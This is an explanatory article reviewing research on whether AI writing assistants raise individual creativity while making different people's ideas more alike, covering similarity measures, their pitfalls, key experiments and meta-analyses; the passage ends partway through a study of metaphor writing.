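# Can AI systems be evaluated on whether they enhance or homogenize human thinking?

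## What does it mean to enhance or homogenize thinking?

In research on artificial intelligence, homogenization is a fall in the variety of ideas that a group of people produce when they use AI, compared with what similar people produce without it. The research mostly concerns large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from very large collections of text and can draft a story, an essay or a list of product ideas on request. Psychologists, computer scientists and management scholars have repeatedly found that using these programs can improve each person's creative work while making different people's work more alike. In the best-known example, a story-writing experiment reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), readers rated AI-assisted stories as more creative, although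 those stories resembled one another more.

The word "creativity" tends to blur the distinctions between a single idea and a pool of ideas, between how good an idea is and how rare it is, and between what people write and how they think. Drawing these distinctions mostly resolves the puzzle.

### One idea and a pool of ideas

Suppose four people each think up a new use for a brick, once alone and once with an AI system, and judges score every idea from 1 to 10. The figures here are invented.

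| Person | Idea without AI | Rating | Idea with AI | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | bookend | 4 | miniature planter | 6 |
| Ben | foot warmer | 5 | miniature planter | 6 |
| Carla | drum | 6 | ground-up pigment | 7 |
| Dev | boat anchor | 5 | miniature planter | 6 |

With AI, the mean rating rises from 5 to 6.25 and all four people do better, but Ana, Ben and Dev now have the same idea. Three of the six possible pairs of people therefore share a concept, whereas none did without AI. Judges who score the ideas one at a time would correctly report an improvement, but the loss of variety is visible only when the ideas are compared with each other.

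So "enhance" and "homogenize" describe changes in two different things. Enhancement is a rise in the average rating of individual pieces of work. Homogenization is a fall in collective diversity, which is how much the ideas in a pool made by many people differ from one another. If Ana, Ben and Dev had come away from the AI with three different ideas of the same quality, the mean would still be 6.25, and the pool would be as varied as it was at the start. A poor tool could also both lower every rating and make the ideas more alike.

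The people doing the work cannot easily notice any of this. Mikeda (2026), in *Individual Gain, Collective Loss*, separates whether an idea is creative from whether it differs from everyone else's. Ana can judge whether her planter is creative by looking at it, but to find out whether it differs from everyone else's idea, she would need to see the other sheets, which current chatbots do not show her. Mikeda calls the result a social dilemma in which each user gains but the common stock of ideas shrinks.

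How much the shrinkage matters depends on what the ideas are for. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, start from the observation that an idea loses value when many other people produce similar ones. That is plainly true of an advertising slogan, but much less true of a plan for tonight's dinner, which is no worse if a stranger is cooking the same thing.

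### Quality and rarity

Most psychologists define a creative product as one that is both original and effective. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023), this is so widely accepted in the field that it is called "the standard definition". The definition requires effectiveness (other versions say "useful", "valuable" or "appropriate") because a meaningless string of letters can be new. Kant made the same point when he wrote that there can be "original nonsense". Some philosophers reject this requirement. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird hold that an elaborate torture device may be creative even if it kills its victims immediately and so fails at its purpose. Experimenters generally keep both criteria and adapt them to the task. Doshi and Hauser, for instance, had readers judge a story's novelty and its usefulness, which included how likely a publisher would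 be to develop the story into a book.

The standard definition of creativity also doesn't specify what originality and effectiveness are relative to. Colin (2017) argues in *Analyzing Ambiguity in the Standard Definition of Creativity* that one can measure originality only against a group or a history, and effectiveness only against a goal or standard. His examples are Betty, a crow who built a kind of tool she had never made or seen another crow make, and Van Gogh, whose reputation rests on a comparison with the whole history of art. Researchers call both creative, but relative to very different contexts. The philosopher Margaret Boden similarly distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. On her account, Newton's calculus was creative even if Leibniz invented it first.

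AI assistance makes this matter in everyday life, not just in the history of science. A chatbot can give Ana an idea that is new to her but that thousands of other users have also received. For questions about a pool, the useful definition of originality is therefore how uncommon or unexpected an idea is compared with other people's ideas on the same task. By that definition, Ana's planter is less original than her bookend, even though its rating went up by two points.

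A narrower pool of ideas would be no great loss if rare ideas were rare because they are bad. *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (Moon, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the human responses furthest from typical AI output were worse, using three tasks: college admissions essays, unusual uses for objects, and advice on an interpersonal problem. It scored each response by how far it lay outside the recurring clusters of ideas in a comparison set. For a brick, building things and weighing things down are the crowded clusters. Grinding the brick up to make dye lies far from both, and stacking bricks for a game of "extreme Jenga" falls between them.

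Responses further from AI did clearly better on five of nine outcomes, and the other four showed no clear difference. Some of the advantages were small. Essays one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) further from the AI responses scored 0.33 standard deviations higher on creativity, but their writers' later college grades were only 0.05 higher. These correlations are evidence against the view that AI merely removes bad ideas, but they do not show that pushing a writer toward rarer ideas would improve the writing.

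Moon and colleagues also found that quality and rarity are associated in human work but not in AI output. Human essays that widened the pool tended to get higher creativity scores from an automatic scorer, with a standardized slope of 0.67. For AI essays, the slope was 0.05. When the task was to come up with unusual uses for objects, the slope was 0.45 for people and −0.11 for the AI. The researchers attribute this to an LLM's ability to vary its wording in ways that earn a high score while repeating a narrow set of underlying ideas. If so, a creativity score is a passable guide to rarity in human work but close to useless for AI work.

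### What people write and how they think

Critics often say that AI homogenizes thinking, but nearly all the measurements are of text. The standard definition of creativity encourages people to conflate the two because it applies to products, although people also call persons and processes creative. *Creativity beyond the isolated mind* (Neroni, 2026) reports the complaint that defining creativity by novelty and usefulness favors outside evaluation over the creator's own experience and process.

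Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *The convergence paradox* that terms used in the homogenization literature, such as "loss of collective diversity", describe a collection of texts, not anyone's state of mind. A set of texts can become less varied while each author feels original, and an author can feel limited by similar outputs when a differently worded request would have given her plenty of variety. In one of their cases, the members of a product team all use the same model with similar prompts, conclude that they have exhausted the possibilities, and stop looking. They stop because of their impression of what the model can produce, although its actual range may be wide.

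Their argument is conceptual and offers no new data, but the logic seems right. Three people who paste in the same planter idea have homogenized their output, but their ideas may be as different as ever tomorrow without the AI. Someone could also lose the habit of searching for alternatives while still handing in varied work. To learn about thinking, researchers have to examine the people as well as the texts, for example by asking for new ideas after taking the AI away.

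### Computing collective diversity

It is easy to compare four brick ideas by eye, but 300 stories make 44,850 pairs, so researchers use software. Usually, a model called an encoder turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings should get similar embeddings. Each embedding can be pictured as an arrow in a space with several hundred dimensions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point the same way. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

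The most common measure of a pool is the mean of this similarity over all pairs:

$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \cos(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $n$ is the number of texts and $x_i$ is the embedding of text $i$. The sum counts each pair twice, once in each order, so dividing by $n(n-1)$ gives the mean over pairs. A higher value means a less diverse pool. Suppose two different uses for a brick have a cosine similarity of 0.7 and two versions of the same use have a cosine similarity of 0.9. The four unaided ideas then have a mean similarity of 0.7. With AI, three pairs have a similarity of 0.9 and three have a similarity of 0.7, so the mean is 0.8.

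Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, show that if every arrow has length 1, the mean pairwise similarity of a large pool is almost exactly the squared length of the average arrow. The more the arrows point in the same direction, the less they cancel out and the longer their average is. Anything the texts have in common will therefore raise the measure, whether or not it has to do with ideas.

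Other researchers measure how similar each text is to the pool's center. Doshi and Hauser compared each story with the average embedding of all the other stories in its experimental condition, and Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, did the same with metaphors. This method gives each text its own score, which helps show which writers are near the middle. However, these scores are higher than pairwise ones. In a large pool where every pair has a cosine of 0.7, each text has a cosine of about 0.84 (the square root of 0.7) with the center, so figures from the two methods can't be compared directly.

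A different approach sorts ideas into concept groups instead of using geometry. One of Azad and Baten's measures is the probability that two randomly drawn ideas express the same underlying use, which is the "3 in 6" in the brick example. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, had an LLM label ideas for fitness products by industry context, psychological need and product form. They then measured how many of the 28 categories and 810 possible combinations a pool of ideas covered, and on how many of the three dimensions two ideas differed on average.

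Counting groups can mislead when one group dominates. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 language models. The models compared time to 37 different things, but 80.5% of the responses included a river. The researchers therefore report an "effective number", which weights each group by its share, so a value of 3 is as diverse as three equally common groups. It was 6.23 for all the responses and only 1.86 for those that used only one metaphor. In the brick example, the effective number falls from 4 to about 1.75.

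### Why a comparison needs an unaided baseline

People repeat one another's ideas even without AI. In the data Azad and Baten used, 109 people working alone gave 604 alternative uses for a shoe, and only 532 of those were distinct, even when any difference in wording counted as a different use. If three of the four brick ideas had already coincided before anyone used AI, then "3 in 6" afterward would show no homogenization. Ideas produced with AI therefore have to be compared with an unaided baseline, meaning the ideas people produce on the same task without AI.

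A high similarity score is easy to overread without a suitable baseline. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues reported that language models converge on similar answers, an "Artificial Hivemind". Their baseline was pairs of answers to unrelated prompts, which have a median cosine similarity of about 0.11. Almost any two answers to the same prompt will look alike by comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined the paper using answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas. The median similarity of these pairs was already 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them passed 0.8, the threshold the earlier paper had treated as convergence. Some of the effect remained, since the original same-prompt pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often. But all these answers came from models, so the results don't show how models compare with people.

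Collecting a usable baseline takes some care. Azad and Baten drew one idea per person so that a few prolific participants could not dominate, and kept duplicates because they were studying repetition. To keep AI and web searches out of the human sample, Deng and colleagues dropped anyone who spent more than 10% of the session on other screens, which cut their sample from 121 people to 99. They also complain that earlier studies often gave the model instructions that the human participants never got, which makes it impossible to tell whether the instructions or the model made the difference.

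Studies report differences on many scales. To compare them, researchers divide the difference between two groups' averages by the spread of scores within the groups, which gives an effect size, written as *d* or *g*. Liu and Shu calculated that access to one AI idea in Doshi and Hauser's experiment raised a story's similarity to its pool by 0.56 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average story from that group was more similar to its pool than about 71% of unaided stories were to theirs.

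### Length, topic, wording and the choice of encoder

Even with a baseline, an embedding measure can be affected by things other than ideas. Text length is the most thoroughly documented of these. Liu and Shu took 20,000 Reddit comments and cut each to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words. With the DeBERTa encoder, mean similarity rose from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150. In an earlier study, Liu had interpreted a shift of just 0.0081 on this measure as a sign that conservative discussion on Reddit had grown more uniform after late 2022, around the arrival of ChatGPT. But conservatives' comments had been getting shorter until 2022 and then stopped. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, 81% of the apparent difference between conservatives and liberals remained.

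The choice of encoder matters about as much. Random pairs of those Reddit comments have a mean cosine similarity of 0.924 under DeBERTa, 0.520 under BGE and 0.111 under mpnet, so a similarity of 0.5 is typical under BGE but very high under mpnet. Text length also affects the scores a lot under BGE but only slightly under mpnet.

Topic mostly complicates measurements of homogenization outside the laboratory, where people aren't all assigned the same task. Liu and Shu found that comments on different threads became more alike in the weeks of major political events, then less alike again within six weeks. People were discussing the same news, but that doesn't mean they had the same thoughts about it.

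Wording also affects embedding-based measures of diversity. In Deng and colleagues' examples, two human suggestions that both amount to eating more fruit every day have a cosine similarity of only 0.37, while two AI product ideas, a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, have a similarity of 0.71. This happens because people phrase the same idea in different ways, while LLMs describe different ideas in a similar style. They estimate that the gap between humans and an LLM is two to three times as large by a standard embedding measure as by their category counts, although both methods rank the conditions in the same order. Azad and Baten also found a larger gap with embeddings. On unusual uses for objects, Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas were 31% as diverse as human ideas by embeddings and 72% as diverse by concept groups.

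*Seeing the Hivemind* (2026) acknowledges the same weakness in its own embedding measures, which cannot separate varied expression from varied ideas. One partial remedy, described in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), is to have an LLM rephrase all 400 human and AI ideas in the sample to remove differences in style, then compare the similarities before and after. Another is to compute similarity twice, as Dong and Yakura did, once for their participants' metaphors alone and once for the metaphors together with the written explanations. Among people who used AI only to polish the explanations, the metaphors stayed about as diverse as those of people without AI, but the combined texts were clearly more alike. Embedding only the combined texts would have made a mostly stylistic loss look like a loss of ideas. Sorting ideas into concept groups avoids the problem of wording,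 but somebody (often an LLM) has to decide how broad a group is, and broad enough groups will make any pool look uniform.

A common correction can also distort the results. It subtracts the average embedding of the whole sample, to remove what all texts share, and then stretches every arrow back to length 1. When Liu and Shu did this to Doshi and Hauser's stories, the effect reversed under all three encoders, making the AI-assisted stories appear more diverse. Those stories lay closer to the overall average, so the subtraction left them with short arrows, and stretching these mostly amplified noise. Liu and Shu recommend comparing texts of similar length instead, and reporting how much of a trend text length alone would produce.

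This doesn't undo the original finding, because without that correction the stories show homogenization under every encoder they tried. Random assignment protects an experiment like Doshi and Hauser's from most of these problems, because whatever else affects similarity should affect both groups. Claims that whole websites or professions have converged since ChatGPT lack that protection because they don't rest on random assignment. Liu and Shu reviewed 31 studies, 12 of which track similarity over time, and judged that 6 of those 12 had a medium or higher risk of mistaking a change in length for a change in content.

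## Do people who use AI produce more similar ideas?

In most experiments since 2023, people given a language model have produced less varied work as a group than people without one. The average difference is fairly small, though, and depends on the task, the model and what the researchers compare AI with.

### Stories written with and without AI ideas

In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, 293 people in the United Kingdom each wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults about an adventure on the open seas, in the jungle or on another planet. A group of 95 wrote without AI. Another 100 could press a button to get one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, and 98 could get up to five ideas. Nobody could reword the request or paste an idea into the story. About 88% of the people who had the button used it, and the researchers analyzed everyone in their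 assigned group, including those who didn't use it.

Then 600 other people rated the stories on a nine-point scale, without knowing that some of the writers had used AI. Stories by writers with access to one AI idea scored 5.4% higher on novelty and 3.7% higher on usefulness than stories by writers without AI. With access to five ideas, the gains were 8.1% and 9.0%. These gains were between about 0.2 and 0.5 points. Readers also found the stories from the five-idea group better written and more enjoyable, but not funnier. The writers' ratings of their own stories showed none of these differences.

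Writers who scored low on a creativity test gained much more from AI than those who scored high. The test, taken before writing, asked for ten words as different from one another as possible, and software scored how far apart their meanings were. Among low scorers, access to five AI ideas raised the stories' novelty by 10.7%, their usefulness by 11.5%, and readers' ratings of how well written they were by up to 26.6%. High scorers gained almost nothing because their unaided stories already did well, and the low scorers' AI-assisted stories caught up with those. Doshi and Hauser found no sign that AI took anyone beyond the level the most creative writers reached alone.

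The AI-assisted stories were also more alike. Doshi and Hauser measured each story's cosine similarity to the rest of its group and multiplied it by 100. Access to one AI idea raised this score by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. These increases are small on a 100-point scale, but they equal 10.7% and 8.9% of the 8.1-point range among unaided stories. That range is an unreliable basis for comparison because it depends entirely on the two most extreme stories. The standard deviation takes every story into account, and Liu and Shu calculated that the effect of one idea was 0.56 standard deviations, which looks moderate.

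The stories probably became more alike because writers stayed close to the suggestions they had seen. Their stories were about 5% more similar to GPT-4's suggestion than unaided stories were to a random suggestion on the same topic. GPT-4 also received an identically worded request every time, so people writing on the same topic probably saw rather similar suggestions. Outside the laboratory, writers can describe their own interests or ask for something odd, so the experiment may have exaggerated the convergence.

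### How the overlap arises

People who can word their own requests to an AI often start by copying the task they were given. In *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, 2024), participants could type whatever they liked into ChatGPT, and 86% pasted in the task exactly as the researchers had written it. Most then made further requests.

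This experiment also distinguishes two possibilities that Doshi and Hauser could not tell apart, because they collected only one story per person. A chatbot might get each person stuck on a theme, making that person's list of ideas repetitive, or it might leave each list as varied as before but make different people's lists overlap more.

Anderson and colleagues recruited 36 people and analyzed the results of 33. Participants had eight minutes per task to list as many ideas as they could. They suggested ways to make a stuffed animal or a jigsaw puzzle more fun, and imagined what would happen if, for example, a fog hid everything except people's feet. They used ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, for half of the tasks and Oblique Strategies for the other half. Oblique Strategies is a deck of cards by the artists Brian Eno and Peter Schmidt, with cryptic advice such as "Turn it upside down".

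Different people's ideas were more similar with ChatGPT than with the cards. The average distance from the center of everyone's ideas was 0.24 with ChatGPT and 0.28 with the cards, an effect size of 0.47. Each person's own ideas were about equally varied with either tool, at an average distance from the center of that person's list of 0.65 with ChatGPT and 0.66 with the cards. People listed about one more idea per task with ChatGPT and covered 27% more categories, so a participant looking at her own list would have had good reason to think that ChatGPT had broadened her thinking.

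However, the evidence for overlap is rather thin. It comes from comparing embeddings, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.00 to 0.07. When the researchers counted ideas that nobody else had, the averages were 0.74 with ChatGPT and 0.97 with the cards, a gap that could easily be chance. The ideas from ChatGPT sessions were also about 28% longer, not counting filler words, and Liu and Shu's work on Reddit comments shows that extra length alone can raise similarity. The null result for individual lists doesn't rule out some narrowing either, because it comes from only 33 people.

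An earlier experiment offers better evidence of where the overlap comes from. For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 professional writers, who wrote 300 argumentative essays on ten questions, including one about the most important things students learn at school. In each session, a writer completed one essay alone, one with GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT. GPT-3 is a "base" model, trained only to continue text. OpenAI trained InstructGPT further on human feedback so that it would give answers people prefer. With either model, writers could press Tab to see five possible continuations.

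The writers used the two models similarly, accepting about 70% of the suggestions from either, and each model contributed roughly a third of the text. Yet only InstructGPT made the essays more alike. Padmakumar and He used software to reduce each essay to its key points and measured how much the wording of these points overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.154 for essays that people wrote alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. The difference between writing with GPT-3 and writing alone could be due to chance.

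They also grouped key points that said nearly the same thing and counted how many distinct points remained. At one setting of the grouping software, the number of distinct points was 94% of the total for solo essays, 93% for essays written with GPT-3 and 88% for those written with InstructGPT. These percentages depend heavily on how loosely the software groups the points, but InstructGPT's was the lowest at every setting.

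Because the writing program recorded every keystroke, Padmakumar and He could trace the loss of variety to the text that InstructGPT contributed, which was repetitive across essays. The text that people typed themselves was as varied as usual. So whether sharing a model makes people's work more alike depends partly on how varied the model's suggestions are, and training on human feedback seems to reduce that variety. But the same training makes models more useful, and practically every commercial chatbot has gone through some version of it.

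### Convergence toward American writing

When writing becomes more alike, some people may have to change theirs more than others. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) examined this with autocomplete, the grey text that some email programs suggest as a person types. Kenneth Arnold and colleagues had already found in a 2020 experiment, cited by Anderson and colleagues, that even a phone keyboard's single-word suggestions encourage predictable writing.

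Agarwal and colleagues recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had lived in their own country all their lives. Each wrote four short texts in English: one each about their favorite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. A random 65 of the 118 participants saw suggestions of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o. In this group, AI supplied on average 53% of the text in the Indians' essays and 42% in the Americans'.

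With AI, texts became more similar within each country, by 0.26 standard deviations among Indians and 0.33 among Americans. The increase between the countries was larger, with an effect size of 0.44. The average cosine similarity between an Indian and an American text on the same topic rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it.

Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so these figures can't show which group moved toward the other. The researchers therefore compared the texts of Indians who had AI with those of Americans who did not, and then did the reverse. AI brought the Indians' texts 0.22 standard deviations closer to unaided American writing, but brought the Americans' texts only 0.12 closer to unaided Indian writing. That difference is small and based on 24 unaided Indians and 29 unaided Americans, so it should be replicated in a larger sample.

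In a separate test with a similar result, Agarwal and colleagues trained a simple program to guess a writer's country from the embedding of a text. It was right 90.6% of the time for unaided texts and 83.5% for AI-assisted ones. For the leave emails, where people have little reason to mention festivals or dishes, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time in the AI group, so very little of the difference between the countries was left.

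The model's suggestions were Western. Its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for food and Christmas for festivals. But most people ignored the suggestions and wrote about what they liked. Sushi appeared in three of the 36 Indian essays written with AI and in none of the 24 written without it. The share who chose Christmas was nearly the same, at 13.9% with AI and 12.5% without.

How people described their choices seems to have changed more. In the researchers' examples, an Indian writing about Diwali without AI mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi, lighting earthen lamps and honoring cows. Another, writing with AI, mentioned family gatherings, gifts and a time "filled with happiness and warmth". A count of concepts would include "Diwali" both times and show no loss. The earlier warnings about embeddings concerned ideas that are rated as similar only because their wording is similar,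 but here the wording carries much of what distinguishes one writer from another.

The study's averages are valid estimates, but their margins of error are wider than its significance tests suggest. The comparison between countries treats 6,960 pairs of texts as independent, although they come from only 118 people and each text appears in dozens of pairs. One Indian participant with an unusual style would affect every pair that contains her work.

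### The argument over Lee and Chung's data

The most public disagreement in this field is about a set of experiments that Byung Cheol Lee and Jaeyeon Chung published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They gave people everyday creative problems, such as thinking of a gift, designing a toy from everyday objects or finding a new use for a household item, and randomly assigned them to work with or without ChatGPT. Each participant submitted one idea, which outside evaluators rated.

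ChatGPT users' ideas scored higher on creativity in all six experiments, with effect sizes from 0.32 to 1.88. Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"*, ran the original code on the original data and got the same main results, so a calculation error is unlikely. Testing whether the effect recurs would require new participants.

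*ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (2025), by Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, reanalyzed Lee and Chung's data by comparing the ideas with each other instead of rating each one. When the task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, 94% of the ideas from ChatGPT users shared overlapping concepts, according to *New in Nature*, a summary from the Mack Institute, the research center where two of the three work. Penn Today, the university's news site, reports that 6% of the AI-assisted ideas were unique, compared with 100% in the group without AI. The 6% figure probably describes the brick-and-fan task too, since it is what remains after 94%, and shouldn't be read as an average over everything Lee and Chung tested.

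The two sets of results are compatible, since one concerns individual ideas and the other concerns the whole pool of ideas. The teams' disagreement is about how to judge a brainstorming tool. The reanalysis matters to a company that asks 50 employees for product ideas, but someone who needs one idea for a birthday present can ignore it.

However, this kind of measure tends to produce extreme contrasts like the one between 6% and 100%. An idea stops being unique as soon as one other person has a similar one, so a concept shared by two people is treated the same as one shared by forty. And if "a toy that blows air at something" counts as one concept, nearly every toy with a fan will overlap.

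Some of the public discussion went beyond the data. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine, quotes a warning that anyone who relies on ChatGPT as their only creative adviser will "soon run out of ideas" because its ideas are too similar to each other. This warning concerns one person making repeated requests, but Lee and Chung collected only one idea from each participant, so their data cannot be used to test it. In Anderson and colleagues' experiment, each person's ideas were as varied with ChatGPT as with the cards.

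### Two estimates of the average effect

A 2025 meta-analysis, which averages results across studies, covered 28 studies with 8,214 participants. People working with AI produced more creative work than people without it, with an effect size of 0.27, but their ideas were less diverse, with an effect size of 0.86. If scores follow a bell curve, a diversity effect of that size means that the typical AI-assisted idea is closer to the rest of its pool than about 81% of unaided ideas are to theirs. However, the diversity estimate used only six observations from four of the 28 studies.

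*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) gives a much lower estimate. De Rooij and Biskjaer searched specifically for studies of homogenization and found 19, with 61 effect sizes in total. A peer-reviewed conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of 0.334. This number is positive because it measures a rise in similarity, whereas the earlier meta-analysis reported a fall in diversity. By the same bell-curve reasoning, the typical AI-assisted idea is closer to its pool than about 63% of unaided ideas are to theirs.

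The later figure deserves more trust, mainly because it draws on almost five times as many studies. A single experiment with a dramatic result, like the toy task, can move an average of four studies a long way. Many studies also report several effects from the same participants, so De Rooij and Biskjaer used a three-level model, which separates the variation within studies from the variation between them. This keeps a study with ten measures of similarity from counting as ten independent studies. The result held up when they varied the analysis. They also checked for publication bias, the tendency for positive findings to get published more easily than null ones, and concluded that it didn't explain the effect.

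Part of the gap between the two estimates could come from how researchers calculate effect sizes. Some divide by the spread of scores across texts or people, and others divide by the spread across pairs of texts. The experiments above use both methods.

| Experiment | Comparison | Unit for the spread | Effect size for similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doshi and Hauser, one AI idea | No AI | Stories | 0.56 |
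| Anderson and colleagues | Card deck | People | 0.47 |
| Agarwal and colleagues, among Americans | No AI | Pairs of texts | 0.33 |
| Agarwal and colleagues, among Indians | No AI | Pairs of texts | 0.26 |

The choice of unit matters more than one might expect. Suppose that the similarity between texts $i$ and $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = m + a_i + a_j + e_{ij}$$

Here $m$ is the average for the pool, $a_i$ and $a_j$ reflect how typical each text is, and $e_{ij}$ covers what is specific to that pair. If the $a$ terms have standard deviation $\sigma_a$, the $e$ terms have $\sigma_e$, and all vary independently, the standard deviation across pairs is $\sqrt{2\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_e^2}$. But if the researchers first average each text's similarity to many others, $a_j$ and $e_{ij}$ mostly average out, and the standard deviation is about $\sigma_a$. AI raises $m$ by the same amount in both cases, so dividing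 by the smaller standard deviation gives an effect size at least $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4, times as large.

In this simple model, Agarwal and colleagues' 0.33 and 0.26 would have been at least 0.47 and 0.37 if they had scored each text separately. With this adjustment, the experiments agree more closely than their raw numbers do. A meta-analysis can also get a higher or lower average depending on how many of its studies scored pairs.

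### Why the task matters

The mix of tasks also affects a meta-analysis's average. De Rooij and Biskjaer found stronger homogenization in tasks that restrict what an answer can be about than in divergent-thinking tasks with few restrictions, where people give many different answers to an open question. "Invent a toy using a brick and a fan" is roughly the restrictive kind. A meta-analysis with mostly restrictive tasks should therefore have a larger average than one with mostly open tasks, even if every study in both is accurate.

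Restrictions may have this effect because a detailed task gives everybody the same detailed request to paste into the chatbot, which then returns nearly the same answer each time. In an open task, more of the variety may come from the users, who start from different memories and interests. The opposite effect would also have been plausible, since restrictions limit unaided people too and so leave less variety for AI to remove. But tasks weren't assigned to studies at random, and the studies with restrictive tasks may also have used different models or given people less freedom in how they used them. With 19 studies, it is hard to separate these explanations. An experiment that varied only the restrictions, with the same model and participant pool, would separate them much better.

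If the pattern is real, the open-ended tasks that psychologists favor could understate the homogenization in professional creative work such as marketing. Most of that work comes with a brief, a budget and a target customer, so it is more like inventing the toy than listing whatever comes to mind.

The average of 0.334 also has limits that more studies of the same kind wouldn't remove. The studies it combines mostly used software to compare texts or had experts rate the variety of meanings in people's work. This is only indirect evidence that generative AI "can indeed lead people to think alike", as PsyPost, a psychology news site, quotes the researchers as saying. De Rooij and Biskjaer report tentative signs that homogenization outlasts the use of AI and appears outside the laboratory, but confirming this would require a different kind of evidence.

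They also argue that an effect too subtle to notice in a single case could have large consequences once very many people use similar systems. That seems likely, but the average alone doesn't establish it, because an experiment with one chatbot and one task can't show how many different systems and requests people use in ordinary life. The experiments by Doshi and Hauser, Anderson and colleagues, Padmakumar and He, and Agarwal and colleagues are also limited by their models, which ranged from GPT-3 to GPT-4o and are now several generations old. Newer models are far more capable, but the comparison between GPT-3 and InstructGPT showed that a more capable model doesn't necessarily produce more variety, so new measurements are needed to know the size of the effect today. Researchers have also found ways of using AI that preserve diversity, and these won't show up in an average over typical uses.

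### Enhanced compared with what?

Studies usually find that people who use AI produce better but less varied ideas. The alternative to AI differs from study to study, however. In Doshi and Hauser's study, the writers without AI had only a text box. This is the natural baseline for unaided work, but many people without a chatbot would search the web. Lee and Chung included people who could search the web, and ChatGPT users' ideas still earned higher ratings. The advantage over unaided work therefore doesn't come simply from having access to information.

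Anderson and colleagues compared ChatGPT with cards that Eno and Schmidt designed to push people in unexpected directions. If the cards made participants' ideas more varied than usual, ChatGPT could look homogenizing by comparison even if it left their ideas exactly as varied as they would have been without any tool. Because the experiment had no third group working without a tool, it shows that the pool of ideas was less varied with ChatGPT than with the cards, but not that ChatGPT reduced variety below the unaided level.

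Participants rated ChatGPT at 78% and the cards at 74% on a standard questionnaire about how well a tool supports creative work, a difference that could be due to chance. But they assigned themselves 48% of the responsibility for the ideas they had with ChatGPT, compared with 64% for the ideas they had with the cards. The most common theme in the interviews was that the cards were harder to use and more rewarding. Someone who brainstorms for enjoyment might reasonably choose the cards, even though they lead to fewer ideas.

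People who use AI can also be compared with AI working alone. In the 2025 meta-analysis, AI alone was about as creative as people alone, with a difference of only 0.05 standard deviations, while people with AI did better on average than people without it. We can't tell from this how much the person adds to what the AI would have produced anyway. The benefit also depends on the user. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, the gain from using AI was substantial for low scorers and close to zero for high scorers.

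The most demanding comparison is with a human partner, because any adviser will pull a person's ideas toward their own. A chatbot differs from a human partner in how many people share it. Suppose 100 people work in 50 pairs, and each pair settles on a single idea that no other pair has. Of the 4,950 ways to choose two of the 100 people, only 50, or about 1%, give two people with the same idea. Now suppose instead that all 100 consult the same chatbot, 30 accept the same suggestion, and the other 70 all keep different ideas of their own. Two people then share an idea in 435 of the 4,950 cases, or about 9%. By this measure, the chatbot users' ideas are less varied, even though most of them kept their own ideas and everyone in the human pairs gave up a separate one.

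## When does AI assistance preserve or widen the range of ideas?

In the last example, the ideas became less varied because 30 people accepted the same suggestion from a chatbot. That would not have happened if the chatbot had suggested something different to each person, or if they had brought their own ideas and asked only for help with the wording. Researchers have tried both, and the ideas stayed about as varied as they were without AI. In another experiment, which mixed AI ideas with other people's, the ideas became more varied.

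### Asking AI for ideas or for wording

Dong and Yakura recruited 644 people in March 2026 to write metaphors in English. About half were native speakers, and the rest spoke 34 other native languages. Each person described four experiences, such as sitting through a boring class or living in a very messy room, by completing "It feels like" and then "This is because". Some worked alone. Others received five metaphors with explanations from GPT-4o, which they could use, change or ignore. A third group thought of a metaphor themselves before GPT-4o offered five ways to explain it.

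People who received AI ideas wrote more similar metaphors than people working alone. Their metaphors' average similarity to the center of the pool was 0.036 higher (*p* < 0.001, meaning chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in a thousand times). This difference is about 0.3 standard deviations, based on the variances Dong and Yakura report, which is close to de Rooij and Biskjaer's average of 0.334 across many studies.

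For people who had help only with the explanation, the increase was 0.007, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.516). A small study can miss a real effect, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.013 to 0.027, so this help probably didn't narrow the pool as much as AI ideas did.

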